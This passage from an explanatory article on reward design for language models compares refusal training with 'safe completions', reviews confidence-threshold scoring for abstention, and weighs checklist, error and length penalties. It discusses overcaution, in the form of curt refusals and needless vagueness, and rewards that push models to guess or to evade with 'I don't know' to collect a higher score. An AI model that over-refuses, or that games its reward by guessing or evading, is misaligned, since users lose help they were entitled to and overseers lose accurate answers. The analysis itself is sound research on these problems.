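| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The curt refusal now scores much lower than an informative one. The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores, since the gain in helpfulness from a minor violation can outweigh its penalty.

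Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Three to five people judged each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| | Rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
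| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Automatic grading on about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. In the controlled pair, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain is due to the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a concrete, appropriate alternative the second highest, much as the training reward does. The human ratings are better evidence because the raters did not see OpenAI's policy and used their own judgment.

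Unsafe responses also became less harmful. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit activities.

Some vagueness in safe completions is deliberate. In response to the pyrotechnics request, GPT-5 leaves out every number the user wanted, but it says so, explains why and points to the relevant standards and the manufacturer's data. The user knows what is missing, whereas someone who reads "the bridge closed in the evening" can't tell that the model could have said more. *ALTSTEER* (2026) has the narrower aim of making refusals more constructive, and it leaves the boundary between answering and refusing where it was.

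### When a model should not answer

Declining to answer is also right when a model doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. A two-way entailment reward has the same flaw, because it gives "I don't know" and a wrong date the same score.

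They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model that knows its own chances does best by following the instruction. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

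A confidence threshold can separate evasion from justified caution. Kalai and colleagues want the model to give the most useful response in which its confidence is at least t. Suppose a question asks for a birthday, and the model's probabilities are 0.30 for 30 September, 0.60 for September and 0.95 for autumn. At a threshold of 0.9, "sometime in autumn" is the best honest answer. At 0.5 it is evasive, because the model could have answered "in September". To tell evasion from caution, a judge needs the answer, the reference and some evidence of what else the model could have answered, such as answers sampled before training. If nearly all of those samples give the same correct date but the trained model names only the season, the reward has probably made it vaguer. Semantic entropy can also help, but it misses questions that a model consistently gets wrong.

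Hedging is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged wrong answers more often than right ones (24.7% versus 11.1%), but three quarters of the wrong answers carried no hedge, and more than a third of the hedged answers were right. When a question left out necessary context, only 5.7% of attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption first. Rewarding cautious phrases would therefore do little unless the caution matched the risk of error.

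A reward can also favor abstention directly. For short questions, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 1 for an exact match with the reference, 0.1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing has the higher expected reward only if the chance of a match is above 10%. But if the comparison is literal, "It's Paris" earns 0 against the reference "Paris", less than "I don't know" does. Strictness about wording can therefore encourage evasion too, because a policy that can answer correctly but can't predict the reference's wording may get more reward for "I don't know".

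### Checklists, coverage and length

A rubric is a checklist of the facts an answer must contain. For the bridge it would have five items, and developers could give the reopening time more weight than the cause. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a factual checklist for each question before training and combines it with a length penalty, a format check and a reward model trained on preferences.

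The direction of entailment still matters with a checklist. For the item "closed at nine", the judge has to check whether the answer entails the item. If it checks only whether the two are compatible, "in the evening" passes again. A checklist also measures recall, so it needs something to stop the model from listing every fact it can.

Separate scores for coverage and errors give developers more control than F1. Suppose each of the five facts adds 0.2 to the score and each wrong claim subtracts c. If an answer already has four facts right, guessing the fifth raises the expected score only if the guess's chance of being right is above c / (0.2 + c). With c = 0.05 this threshold is 20%, and with c = 0.6 it is 75%, the same as under Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.75. F1 sets an arbitrary threshold of 44%, because leaving out the fifth fact scores 0.89, a right guess scores 1 and a wrong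 guess scores 0.8.

With a penalty as high as c = 0.6, the answer with four correct facts and one wrong one scores 0.2, the same as the answer with a single correct fact. That may suit a question about medicine doses, but for a travel notice it would push an uncertain model back towards saying very little.

Penalties for errors also don't discourage true but unnecessary detail, such as the facts about immigration law. A length penalty discourages it, but also discourages information the user needs. It works best when the allowed length depends on the request, since a complete answer about the causes of a war needs more than the two sentences that are enough for the bridge.
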